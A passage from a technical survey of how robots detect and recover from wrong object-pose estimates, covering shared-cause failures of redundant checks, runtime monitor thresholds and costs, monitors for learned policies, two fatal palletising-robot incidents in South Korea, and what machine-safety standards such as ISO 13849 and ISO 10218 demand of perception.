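| Transfer, joints | 97% (69 of 71) | 97% (77 of 79) |
| Transfer, image | 99% (70 of 71) | 99% (78 of 79) |
| Insertion, joints | 65% (31 of 48) | 81% (83 of 102) |
| Insertion, image | 94% (45 of 48) | 99% (101 of 102) |

Joint data alone were almost enough to detect failed transfers of the cube, which Bedi attributes to the changed load on the arm when the transfer failed. For the peg, the check based on joint data missed about a third of the failures and raised false alarms for a fifth of the good insertions. Adding force data made no measurable difference.

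Bedi warns that even these joint results are optimistic. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the average velocity feature was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The simulator had no sensor noise, so the classifier could use this small difference, which noise on a real robot would probably hide. The difference grew to almost 4% in the next 100 steps, so noise might not hide all of the signal.

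The controller was also given the peg's true position and steered towards it, so its movements depended on how far the peg had been displaced, which helped the classifier predict failure. Using the true position also means that wrong pose estimates did not cause the failed insertions, so the study tests the detection of failed tasks rather than of pose errors. It covers two tasks and one random seed, and Bedi leaves tests on real robots to future work.

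### Before and after contact

Checks before contact can prevent a bad grasp, but they often depend on the same data that produced the pose. Schneider and colleagues use a small network to predict whether a grasp will succeed, and the robot does not attempt the grasp if the network predicts failure. The network's inputs include the estimated pose and the shares of model points that lie within one centimetre and within two centimetres of a measured point. If a reflection has distorted the point cloud, it can cause errors in both ICP and this prediction. Plausibility tests also take into account gravity and the shape of the surroundings, but if the system locates the table with the same camera, a calibration error can shift the estimated positions of the table and the object together, so the wrong pose can still look plausible.

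Touch locates the object in the robot's own frame, without the camera. It can therefore reveal the half-degree calibration error from the previous section, which leaves all the image residuals unchanged. If the fingers repeatedly contact objects 7 mm to the same side of their predicted positions, the camera's calibration is a likely cause.

To test a pose by touch, the robot has to move based on that pose, which may be wrong. A finger moving at 250 mm per second that takes 50 ms to stop travels more than 12 mm after contact, enough to knock over a bottle. At 10 mm per second it travels half a millimetre, so a slow approach can test the pose with little risk of damage, though it takes longer.

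Checks on gripper opening and weight come later still. If the fingers stop 90 mm apart instead of 60 mm, the pose error has already led to a bad grasp, but the robot can still put the carton down before trying to insert it into a slot. An image of the finished task can show whether the carton is in the right place, but any damage from the insertion has already happened by then.

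## Whether the checks can all be wrong together

A plausibility test can miss a calibration error if the same camera locates both the object and the table. More generally, trusting a pose because several checks accept it relies on an argument from agreement:

1. Two sources agree on the pose.
2. They would rarely make the same error.
3. Therefore both are probably right.

A robot can measure the agreement, but the second premise is an assumption about the sources. That assumption is false if the sources are prone to common-cause failures, in which one cause makes both an estimate and its check wrong.

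### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose two estimators each give a bad pose for 5% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images.

Now suppose a fifth of each estimator's errors come from glare that misleads both. The glare then affects 1% of images. In the other 99%, each estimator is wrong about 4% of the time for reasons of its own, so the share of images for which both are wrong is

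0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116.

Both estimators would be wrong for about 1.2% of images, nearly five times the figure for independent errors. Adding a third estimator of the same quality hardly helps if glare causes errors in it too. All three would be wrong for 1.0% of images, compared with 0.0125% if their errors were independent.

The independence assumption is even more misleading for more accurate estimators. If each is wrong on only 1% of images and a fifth of the errors still have a shared cause, both are wrong on 0.21% of images, about 20 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

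### Wrong together or wrong in the same way

A comparison misses an error only if both estimators give nearly the same wrong pose. If one places the object 40 mm too far left and the other 40 mm too far right, their estimates differ by 80 mm and the comparison raises an alarm.

Independent errors rarely match if they can point in any direction. For example, if bad position estimates are spread evenly over a cube with 100 mm sides, two of them lie within 10 mm of each other about 0.4% of the time. If two estimators are each independently wrong on 5% of images, both are wrong on 0.25%, and their bad estimates match this closely on only about one image in 100,000. But if every bad pose of the glue bottle is the same flip, the estimators agree whenever both are wrong, so comparing them misses the full 0.25% even though their errors are independent.

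In the worst case for the glare example, glare always leads both estimators to the same wrong pose. Both are right for about 91% of images and agree on a wrong pose for 1%, so about 1.1% of the accepted poses are bad. Comparing the estimators is still useful, since 5% of poses were bad without the comparison, but the check is much weaker than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Independently written programs

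Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by running several versions and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

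Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, report that a single version failed on an average of 700 inputs per million, and a group of three on 40 per million. They counted a group as failing if at least two of its versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, groups would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs per million. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but groups still failed more than 20 times as often as they would have with independent failures.

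Critics argued that better development methods would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answer that a later NASA experiment, which used a method close to the one the critics preferred, also found dependent failures. Its 20 programs failed on an average of 6,000 inputs per million, and groups of three failed on 200 per million. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about 110 per million at most, so dependence had a much smaller effect than in the earlier experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that duplication works better for hardware because parts that wear out fail independently, while design faults may not.

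Different faults could make programs fail on the same input, and many of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Hard images could have the same effect on pose estimators. Suppose 10% of images are hard, and each of two estimators is wrong on 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 5% of all images. Even if their errors are independent within each group of images, both are wrong on 1.7% of all images, more than in the glare example.

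However, the experiment measured how often versions fail together, not how often they give the same wrong output. A robot that can stop safely only needs to detect that the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that worked this way. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnected if its two programs continued to disagree, and a Swedish railway system switched its signals to red.

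Testing can reveal dependence if joint errors are common enough. In the example above, 2,000 images with known poses would be expected to produce 5 joint errors if the errors were independent, and 23 with the shared glare. Much lower joint error rates are impractical to test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two sources fail together less than once in a million picks, a robot would need about three million picks without a joint failure, which takes almost a year at one pick every ten seconds.

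### What pose checks share

An estimate and its check can share several possible causes of error:

- **Training data:** Two networks trained on renderings of clean parts may both fail on a rusty one.
- **3D model:** An outdated model can mislead every check that uses it.
- **Segmentation mask:** If the mask covers an identical part next to the target, the pose, the outline and the masked depth data can all agree on the wrong part.
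- **Lighting:** A reflection can create a false edge in the colour image and also distort the depth data.
- **Calibration:** A knocked mount shifts the estimates from every camera on it.
- **Clock:** If the system records every image as 50 ms later than it was, all estimates for parts on a belt moving at 200 mm per second are 10 mm off in the same direction.

The table ranks the main kinds of check by how much they have in common with a pose estimated from a colour image, roughly from most to least. The order depends on the installation.

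| Check | What it usually shares with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Keypoint residuals | Network, image, 3D model, calibration and clock |
| Second network on the same image | Image, 3D model, calibration and clock, often also mask and training data |
| Depth data from the same mount | 3D model, mask, calibration and clock |
| Same estimator with a separate camera | Network, training data and 3D model, often also lighting and clock |
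| Physical plausibility | 3D model, often also the camera that locates the table |
| Touch and gripper opening | 3D model and the robot's joint readings |
| Separate measurement of the finished task | Little except the definition of success |

A check that shares less with the pose estimator can still be less thorough. One touch on a flat face tests only one of the six pose numbers, while a second network tests all six.

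Estimators that seem different can also share a source of error. The three that Shi and colleagues compared all rely on a PnP solver and the same object size, so if that size is wrong, they may all give the same wrong distance.

Even different sensors can fail together. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, simulated a self-driving car approaching a deer. The car had obstacle detectors for a camera, a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The radar found the deer and the camera's detector did not, so a comparison raised an alarm about seven seconds before the collision. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the camera's and the LiDAR's detectors missed it. Because their outputs matched, the alarm stopped. This is one simulated scene, so it doesn't show how often such detectors share an error.

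Developers can look for shared causes of error by creating them on purpose. They can change the size of the 3D model, delay the clock or move the mask to a neighbouring part, then record which checks raise an alarm. If no check detects a change, the system has no protection against that cause.

### Finding the faulty part

A failed comparison shows that at least one source is probably wrong, but not which one. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies a 1960s theory of computers that test one another to this problem. It represents each sensor or piece of software as a module and each test as an arrow from one module to another. In this model, a test by a working module is always correct, while a test by a faulty module may give any result. The list of all test results is called the syndrome.

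A system is t-diagnosable if every possible syndrome identifies all the faulty modules, provided there are no more than t of them. A system with n modules has this property if and only if

- n ≥ 2t + 1,
- at least t other modules test each module, and
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

Suppose networks A and B estimate a pose from colour images and C estimates it from depth data. The system compares every pair of estimates. Each comparison passes if both estimates are right and fails if exactly one is wrong.

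| Wrong estimates | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A and B, different poses | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A and B, same pose | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three, same pose | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With three modules, A, B and C, t can be at most 1. Any single wrong estimate produces a distinct syndrome, but if A and B give the same wrong pose, the checks give the same results as if only C were wrong. A majority vote then rejects the only correct estimate.

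If each estimator is wrong on 5% of images, A and B share a fifth of their errors as in the glare example, and C's errors are independent, then A and B agree on a wrong pose while C is right on 0.95% of images. C alone is wrong on about 4.6%. So when A and B outvote C, they are wrong about 17% of the time.

Adding modules helps only if the tests connect them well. Antonante and colleagues describe a system with 11 modules that locates a self-driving car. The first condition would allow up to five faults and the second up to two, but the third allows only one because a group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group.

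Tests across time can raise t, the limit on the number of faults. For three modules that produce data 100 times per second, combining three successive moments raises t from 1 to 3. But the theory counts each module at each moment separately, so one module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults, which reaches the limit.

The limit on how many faults the system can identify also depends on how reliable the tests are. The driving study by Antonante and colleagues used 18 tests to compare the outputs of the three detectors and the software that combines them. If a test always fails when anything it checks is faulty, the limit is five faults. If a test may pass when everything it checks is faulty, the limit drops to three. If a test may pass even when only one of the things it checks is faulty, there is no guarantee.

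Practical comparisons are often of this last type because they have to tolerate noise. The study treated a position error above 2.5 m as a fault and used the same limit for comparisons. If one detector is off by 3 m and another by 1 m in the same direction, their positions differ by only 2 m, so the comparison passes even though the first detector is faulty.

One of the study's methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. In the example with A, B and C, it would wrongly identify C as faulty if A and B shared an error. Another method uses a factor graph to find the most likely set of faults. It learns from labelled examples how often each test detects a fault or raises a false alarm, and developers can also specify which faults tend to occur together.

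In the simulated driving scenes, the factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. A simple rule that always attributed a failed comparison to the less reliable source reached 92.4%. The factor graph missed about a third of the faults that were present (67% recall). It detected whether anything was wrong with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed. The factor graph did worse here because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

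### Comparing the effects of possible faults

Another way to find a fault is to work out how each possible cause would affect the test results. Suppose a robot's fingers keep finding parts on a moving belt 10 mm from their estimated positions. Either a clock error or a calibration error could explain this. Slowing the belt to half speed would show which explanation is better, because a clock error would then produce a difference of 5 mm, while a calibration error would still produce 10 mm.

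Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, automate this kind of reasoning. Their system computes six test values from camera data, including the number of visible feature points, the sharpness of the image and the movement between frames. For each possible fault, it predicts the distribution of these values for a given movement of the robot. It then updates the weight wᵢ of each fault by

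new wᵢ = wᵢ · p(r | u, fault i) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(r | u, fault j),

where r is the set of observed test values and u the control input that moves the robot. Suppose three faults start with equal weights, and the observed values have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under them. The weights become 60%, 30% and 10%. A second observation with the same probabilities changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%.

The system can also choose movements that make the faults easier to tell apart. If pᵢ is the predicted distribution of test values for fault i and p₀ the distribution without any fault, the value of a movement for identifying fault i is

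D(pᵢ ‖ p₀) + Σ D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ), summed over all other faults j.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is high if the movement makes the fault visible, and the second is high if the movement distinguishes the fault from the others. The system weights these values by how likely each fault currently seems and subtracts a penalty for straying from the planned path.

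Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that uses keypoints to estimate its pose relative to an asteroid. The faults were an unexpected rotation of the camera, a damaged lens and poor visibility. When the faults were severe, every method, including one that used only fixed thresholds, identified them within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own movements succeeded when the faults were mild, and random movements did worse.

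This approach handles some common-cause failures because it treats a damaged lens that affects several tests as one fault. But it assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that developers have listed it in advance. The weights of the listed faults always add up to 100%, so if the real cause is an unlisted fault, such as an outdated 3D model, the system can still attribute the error to the lens.

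## From an alarm to a decision while the robot runs

A runtime monitor computes residuals while the robot works and raises an alarm when one of them crosses a threshold. The robot's software then has to decide whether to use the pose, look again or stop. A stricter threshold catches more bad poses but also interrupts more good picks.

### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose the residual is the average difference between the measured depth and the depth that the pose predicts. Suppose also that it follows a Gaussian with a mean of 5 mm for good poses and 10 mm for bad ones, and a standard deviation of 1.7 mm for both. The two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With a threshold of 7.8 mm, the monitor catches 90% of the bad poses and raises a false alarm for 5% of the good ones.

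This monitor's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of poses that are bad. If it is 3.5%, 10,000 poses include 350 bad ones and 9,650 good ones. The monitor flags 315 of the bad poses and about 480 of the good ones, so only about 40% of its alarms are real. It misses the other 35 bad poses, or 0.35% of all poses. A robot that makes one pick every ten seconds would get about 29 alarms an hour, 17 of them false, and would still act on a bad pose slightly more than once an hour, compared with about 13 times an hour without the monitor.

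### What a stop and a collision cost

An alarm pays off if acting on the pose would cost more, on average, than stopping. Let p be the probability that the pose is bad, C the cost of acting on a bad pose and S the cost of an alarm. The robot should hold back if

p · C > S, or p > S / C.

If another image takes 10 seconds and clearing up after a collision takes 30 minutes, the robot should take another image before acting whenever p exceeds 0.6%. If the worst outcome is a dropped carton that takes 20 seconds to clear up, the threshold rises to 50%.

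The table applies both costs to the 10,000 poses, assuming that every alarm costs 10 seconds and ends with a good pose.

| Threshold | Missed errors | False alarms | Real share of alarms | Time lost, 30-minute collisions | Time lost, 20-second drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 350 | 0 | – | 175 h | 1.9 h |
| 9.0 mm | 97 | 90 | 74% | 49 h | 1.5 h |
| 7.8 mm | 35 | 480 | 40% | 20 h | 2.4 h |
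| 6.5 mm | 7 | 1,820 | 16% | 9.5 h | 6.0 h |

The threshold with the most false alarms is the best of these when collisions have serious consequences. But if failures have only minor ones, the 7.8 mm threshold wastes more time than having no monitor. A robot that does both kinds of work therefore needs a different threshold for each.

The rule requires a probability, but the residual is in millimetres. Developers can learn the conversion from labelled examples, as Meta Pose does, but the result depends on the base rate of failures. A classifier trained on data in which half of the poses fail will give probabilities that are far too high when only 3.5% do.

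This calculation works when a factory can express the costs in time or money. If a collision could injure someone, safety rules determine when the machine must stop.

### Thresholds from successful runs

A new robot cell has few recorded failures, so developers often set the threshold from successful runs alone. They can use conformal prediction on the highest score in each run to choose a threshold that about 5% of similar successful runs will exceed, causing false alarms. This method does not limit the rate of missed errors, because it uses no data from failed runs.

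The highest score in a run matters because a monitor may check many images during one task. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 20 checks would interrupt 64% of good runs.

The actual false alarm rate can also differ from the chosen one. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested a monitor that compares objects' paths with those in successful demonstrations. When they set the nominal alarm rate to 5%, the monitor flagged 0.2% to 3% of steps in normal runs. At a nominal 99%, it flagged only 10% to 15%. This is partly because the theory concerns whole runs while these figures count single steps, but an operator who relied on the nominal rate would still be badly misled.

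### Possible responses

The best response depends on the likely cause of the alarm. Running the estimator again on the same image is quick, but many estimators would return the same pose, so the second attempt needs a different method or starting point. A new image from the same position helps with random noise, but not with a reflection or an object blocking the view. Moving the camera can help with those two problems. It can also resolve a degenerate input, which no further computation on the first image can do.

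A robot that picks parts from a bin can skip a part whose pose is doubtful and take another. This takes little time, but the difficult parts stay behind, so the share of bad poses rises as the bin empties. Slowing down reduces the damage a wrong pose can do, but doesn't improve the pose. A person can resolve cases that the software can't, but if each of the 29 alarms an hour took a minute, a single robot would occupy someone for almost half the working day. Stopping the robot is the last resort, and it doesn't stop a conveyor belt or a part that is slipping out of the gripper.

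Retries need a limit. Suppose an object produces a bad pose every time, and the monitor catches each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance that a bad pose gets through is 10% on the first attempt but 41% within five.

### Finding the cause and repairing it

Schneider and colleagues built a system that uses a second network to diagnose the problem when the grasp-success predictor described earlier rejects a pose from ICP. The network picks one of three causes, and the system applies a repair designed for that cause.

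In simulation, the grasp-success predictor only had to classify ADD as above or below a limit, and it was right in 92% of 3,000 scenes. After training on 252 real grasp attempts, it correctly predicted the outcomes of 87 of 108 others (80.5%).

The second network classifies the measured point cloud as noisy, partly hidden, or badly initialized, meaning that the object is far from the pose where ICP starts. After training on 4,700 simulated scenes and 150 real samples, it classified the cause correctly for 83.8% of 50 other real samples. If the predictor caught 80% of the failures and the classifier was right about 84% of those, about two thirds of all failures would get the right repair.

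If the starting pose is bad, the system tries others. It runs ICP from each one and scores the result by the share of model points that have a measured point nearby, minus the typical distance between the matched points. An optimizer uses the scores to choose the next starting pose. This search can't correct an error that leaves the score unchanged, such as a flip of a nearly symmetrical object.

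For occlusion, the arm moves its camera to a viewpoint from which more of the object is visible.

If the point cloud is noisy, a third network repairs it before ICP runs again. The network compares patches of the cloud with the object's 3D model, predicts how far the centre of each patch has shifted, and moves the surrounding points to correct the shift. This restores only the rough shape, which is enough because ICP tolerates small errors. But a good fit to a repaired cloud is weaker evidence than a good fit to the original, since the network may move the points towards the model even when the real object differs from it.

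The table shows the share of successful grasps for the full system and for FoundationPose in the staged scenes mentioned earlier. There were 20 scenes for each problem, with foil and opened cans as the source of noise.

| Problem | ICP alone | ICP with repair | FoundationPose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad starting pose | 0% | 55% | 85% |
| Noise | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| Occlusion | 10% | 70% | 70% |

In total, ICP with repair succeeded in 41 of 60 grasps (68%) and FoundationPose in 37 (62%). The paper's text gives 60% for the repair system, which contradicts its table, but the two systems are about equal overall on either figure. With noise, ICP with repair succeeded 16 times and FoundationPose 6 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With bad starting poses, ICP with repair succeeded 11 times and FoundationPose 17 times. That difference could be chance, although FoundationPose plausibly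 has an advantage because it doesn't need a starting pose.

The test favours the repair system because it included only the three causes the system was designed and trained to handle. The system would still assign an outdated 3D model, for example, to one of these three classes and trigger the wrong repair.

### Better estimators or detection with repair

A better estimator prevents errors, so the robot doesn't have to stop and recover from them. It also doesn't require a list of possible causes or a chain of extra networks, each of which can be wrong.

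Detection with repair has the advantage when the first image lacks enough information, as with the glue bottle's hidden letters, because the robot can move its camera. It can also save time and energy because easy cases need only a simple estimator. Schneider and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds and 10 joules per estimate for ICP, compared with 1.36 seconds and 378 joules for FoundationPose. If each repair took five seconds, the average time would stay below FoundationPose's as long as fewer than 26% of picks needed one.

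The two approaches can also work together, and Schneider and colleagues propose adding detection and repair to stronger estimators. In the earlier example, the monitor reduced undetected errors from 3.5% of poses to 0.35%. An estimator that was wrong only 0.35% of the time would achieve the same without any alarms. Using both would reduce undetected errors to 0.035%, provided the monitor still caught 90% of the bad poses. That is doubtful, because a good estimator's remaining errors may be the hardest to detect. Even if it did, only about 6% of the alarms would be real, so each response would have to take little time and effort.

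### Limiting the motion

Hu and colleagues place an execution gate between the pose estimator and the robot arm. The gate flags a pose as unreliable if the average reprojection error is too large, if the solver did not find a good fit, or if the target is too far away for its size. The arm then either ignores the new pose or moves only a fixed fraction of the way towards it.

In 300 alignment trials, the gate intervened 54 times. Fourteen trials failed, compared with 22 of 300 without the gate, and the largest position error fell from 14.8 to 12.3 mm. The drop of eight failures could be due to chance. Most of the interventions were probably false alarms, since only about 22 of the trials would probably have failed without the gate.

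The distance test divides the camera's distance from the target by the target's size and triggers when the result is large, so it flags distant targets, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard for close-range work. It may still be useful, because most failures occurred at long range.

A more serious problem is that the paper does not explain how gated trials could count as successes. If the gate blocks or shortens the only move in a trial, the arm should stop short of the target, yet at least 40 of the 54 gated trials were counted as successes.

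Shortening a move makes more sense when the robot takes another image afterwards. If the estimated position is 10 mm off and the arm moves halfway, the error shifts the arm by only 5 mm before a new estimate can correct it.

### Policies that never output a pose

Some robots use a learned policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements without computing an object's pose. A monitor then has no pose to project into the image or test for overlap with the table, but it can still check whether successive actions are consistent and whether the task is making progress.

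*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for policies that plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8, the old and new plans overlap for the other 8. A large difference between the two plans over those steps suggests that the policy is behaving erratically.

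These policies choose their actions partly at random, and two good plans may pass an obstacle on different sides. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. If Aₜ and Bₜ are the old and new distributions over the shared steps at moment t, the score is

η = Σₜ D(Aₜ, Bₜ),

where D is a statistical distance. The sum grows over the whole run, so it can reveal a slight but persistent jitter. Sentinel raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

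A policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent, for example by placing an object in the wrong spot. To detect this, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect a stalled task.

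Combining the two checks matters most for consistent failures. In simulated tests that mainly produced such failures, the action check caught 44% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair, the action check caught 8 of 10 failures, the video check caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The threshold also came from only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

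The action check did worse in later tests with other policies. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. Guessing gives 50%. The check reached 51% to 58% in three simulated settings and 55% to 72% on three real tasks.

The researchers' own monitor reached 71% to 90% on the real tasks. It learns from both failed and successful runs. It predicts what the scene will look like after the proposed action, so it can raise an alarm before the robot moves. They only recorded these alarms, so the results don't show how many failures the robot could have avoided.

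*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connects its monitor to a recovery system. The monitor uses only the task instruction and camera images to estimate which phase the task is in, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the robot has failed or finished. It was trained first on 25 hours of robot recordings without phase, failure or completion labels, then on a small number of labelled runs.

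With 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time but was much worse at recognizing failures. Its average precision for failures, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was 45.9%, compared with 59.4% for a competing model. With 100 labelled runs, its average precision rose to 72.0%, the best in the comparison. Learning to recognize the normal course of a task apparently takes fewer examples than learning to recognize failures.

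In 40 real trials, two arms passed a reel from one to the other and packed it into a box. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. It completed 35 trials, which fits the three missed failures and two unsuccessful recoveries. Each judgement took about 0.2 seconds. No false alarm triggered a recovery, but with 40 trials the true rate could still be as high as 7% of trials. Ajith and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction in future to decide when the system should withhold a judgement, request more images or involve a person.

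A monitor that follows a task in detail can still miss a pose error. Rolland and colleagues point out that action checks overlook a robot that moves normally but handles the wrong object. Their monitor can detect this because it tracks each object and its position relative to the others. In one test, it detected a misplaced cup even though each object's path looked normal on its own. But it represents each object only by its centre, so it would miss a glue bottle standing in the right place with its letters facing backwards. The researchers describe 6D pose estimates as a natural next addition.

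## What safety rules require of robot perception

Machine safety rules deal with the risk of injury, so most pose errors fall outside them. A robot that sets down the glue bottle with its letters facing backwards has failed at its task, but nobody gets hurt. Even a robot that drops every second part can do so without endangering anyone if it works in a locked cell. Reliability, which is about whether the pick succeeds, doesn't guarantee safety either, because a robot that never misses a pick can still break the arm of a person who reaches into its path.

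### When a pose error can injure someone

A pose error becomes a safety problem when a person is close enough to be hurt by the result. Suppose an estimate is 20 mm off, so the gripper closes too near the edge of a 2 kg casting. The casting slips out 1 m above the floor and lands at 4.4 m per second. If a fence keeps people away, the fall damages only the casting, but next to an open workbench it can break someone's foot.

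A wrong orientation can be just as dangerous. Robots that work beside people often limit contact force, but a force that is harmless when applied by a blunt surface may injure when applied by a sharp one. A force of 100 N spread over 1 cm² of padding gives a pressure of 1 N/mm². If a flipped pose leaves the corner of a sheet-metal part pointing at the person, the same force may act on 1 mm², making the pressure 100 times higher. The part can then cut the person even though the robot stays within its force limit.

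The system can also mistake a person for an object. Most estimators return a pose for whatever the detector passes on, so they may treat a gloved hand in a bin as the part it is reaching for.

### The 2023 death in South Korea

Early news reports attributed a death in November 2023 to a mistake of this sort. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cites a report by the news agency Yonhap that the robot apparently malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box". The victim, who worked for a robotics company, was checking a machine that stacked boxes of bell peppers on pallets in Goseong county when the robot pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of his injuries.

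A day later, the police gave a different account. *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (Kim, Associated Press) quotes the head of the local investigations department, who said the robot was a simple machine without artificial intelligence. Another officer, speaking anonymously, said its sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. The officer rejected the idea that the robot had confused the man with a box.

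The police said early evidence pointed to human error, but they were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed. According to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box*, reported problems with the robot's sensor had delayed the test by two days. These reports do not establish that the sensor problems contributed to the death, and no final finding on the cause appears to be public.

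If the anonymous officer is right, the sensor may have worked correctly, since it detected a box that was there and the robot moved to pick it up. A more accurate pose would not have helped, because the robot needed to stay still while a person was within reach. Human error isn't a sufficient explanation either, since it is foreseeable that a technician will stand close to a robot during a test.

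A second death in the same county also happened during a test. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that robotic palletising equipment at a food factory developed a fault on 21 September 2026. Staff stopped it, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave the area. They restarted it without noticing a man still tidying products on a pallet. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. The police were still investigating at the end of the month.

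Both men were close to the machine because it was under test or had just stopped. Pose monitors can add to this hazard if someone has to enter the cell to clear each false alarm. The monitor in the previous section raised 17 false alarms an hour.

### Hazard analysis and performance levels

Hazard analysis covers the machine's whole life, including setup, cleaning and repairs. Engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone. They judge each one by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether a person could get out of the way. Where possible, they remove the hazard through design, for example by rounding a sharp gripper finger. They add protective devices for the hazards they cannot remove, and rely on warnings and training only for the remaining risks.

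Protective devices perform safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping the arm within half a second when the cell door opens and keeping it still until someone outside resets it. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions by performance level, from a to e. A function that protects people from a serious injury they could hardly escape typically needs level d if they are rarely exposed to the hazard and level e if they are often exposed.

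Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously. The last two columns of the table show how long a test would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that the failure rate is no higher than the upper end of the range.

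| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Test hours | Years on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |

Besides limiting the failure rate, ISO 13849 defines categories for the structure of the control system. In category 3, which designers often combine with level d, no single fault may disable the safety function. This usually requires two channels and measures against common-cause failures that would disable both.

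A new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was published in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper and the workpiece. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition also includes requirements for collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace.

The previous edition required level d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, the new edition largely drops this rule. Instead, an informative annex in Part 2 lists almost all conceivable safety functions of a robot application and assigns a level to each. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, however, still gives level d with category 3 as a minimum, or one of two alternatives from a related standard. One alternative requires fewer than 4.43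 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate on one robot would take about 770 years. The two accounts are compatible if KEBA means the robot's built-in functions. IDEC, a maker of safety devices, lists a binding annex in Part 1 on the performance of those functions.

### Why testing alone cannot demonstrate level d

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of running for T hours without one is exp(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, a failure-free test must last until that chance has dropped to 5%:

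T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of testing without such a failure. That is about 340 years on one robot, or 3.4 years on a hundred robots. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 4.7 million hours. If the network is retrained, the test has to start again.

Makers of conventional safety devices don't need such tests because they can calculate the failure rate from data on the components, the number of channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They control design errors through strict development procedures. For a neural network, the same calculation covers the computer it runs on but not the network's mistakes, because there are no failure-rate data for trained weights.

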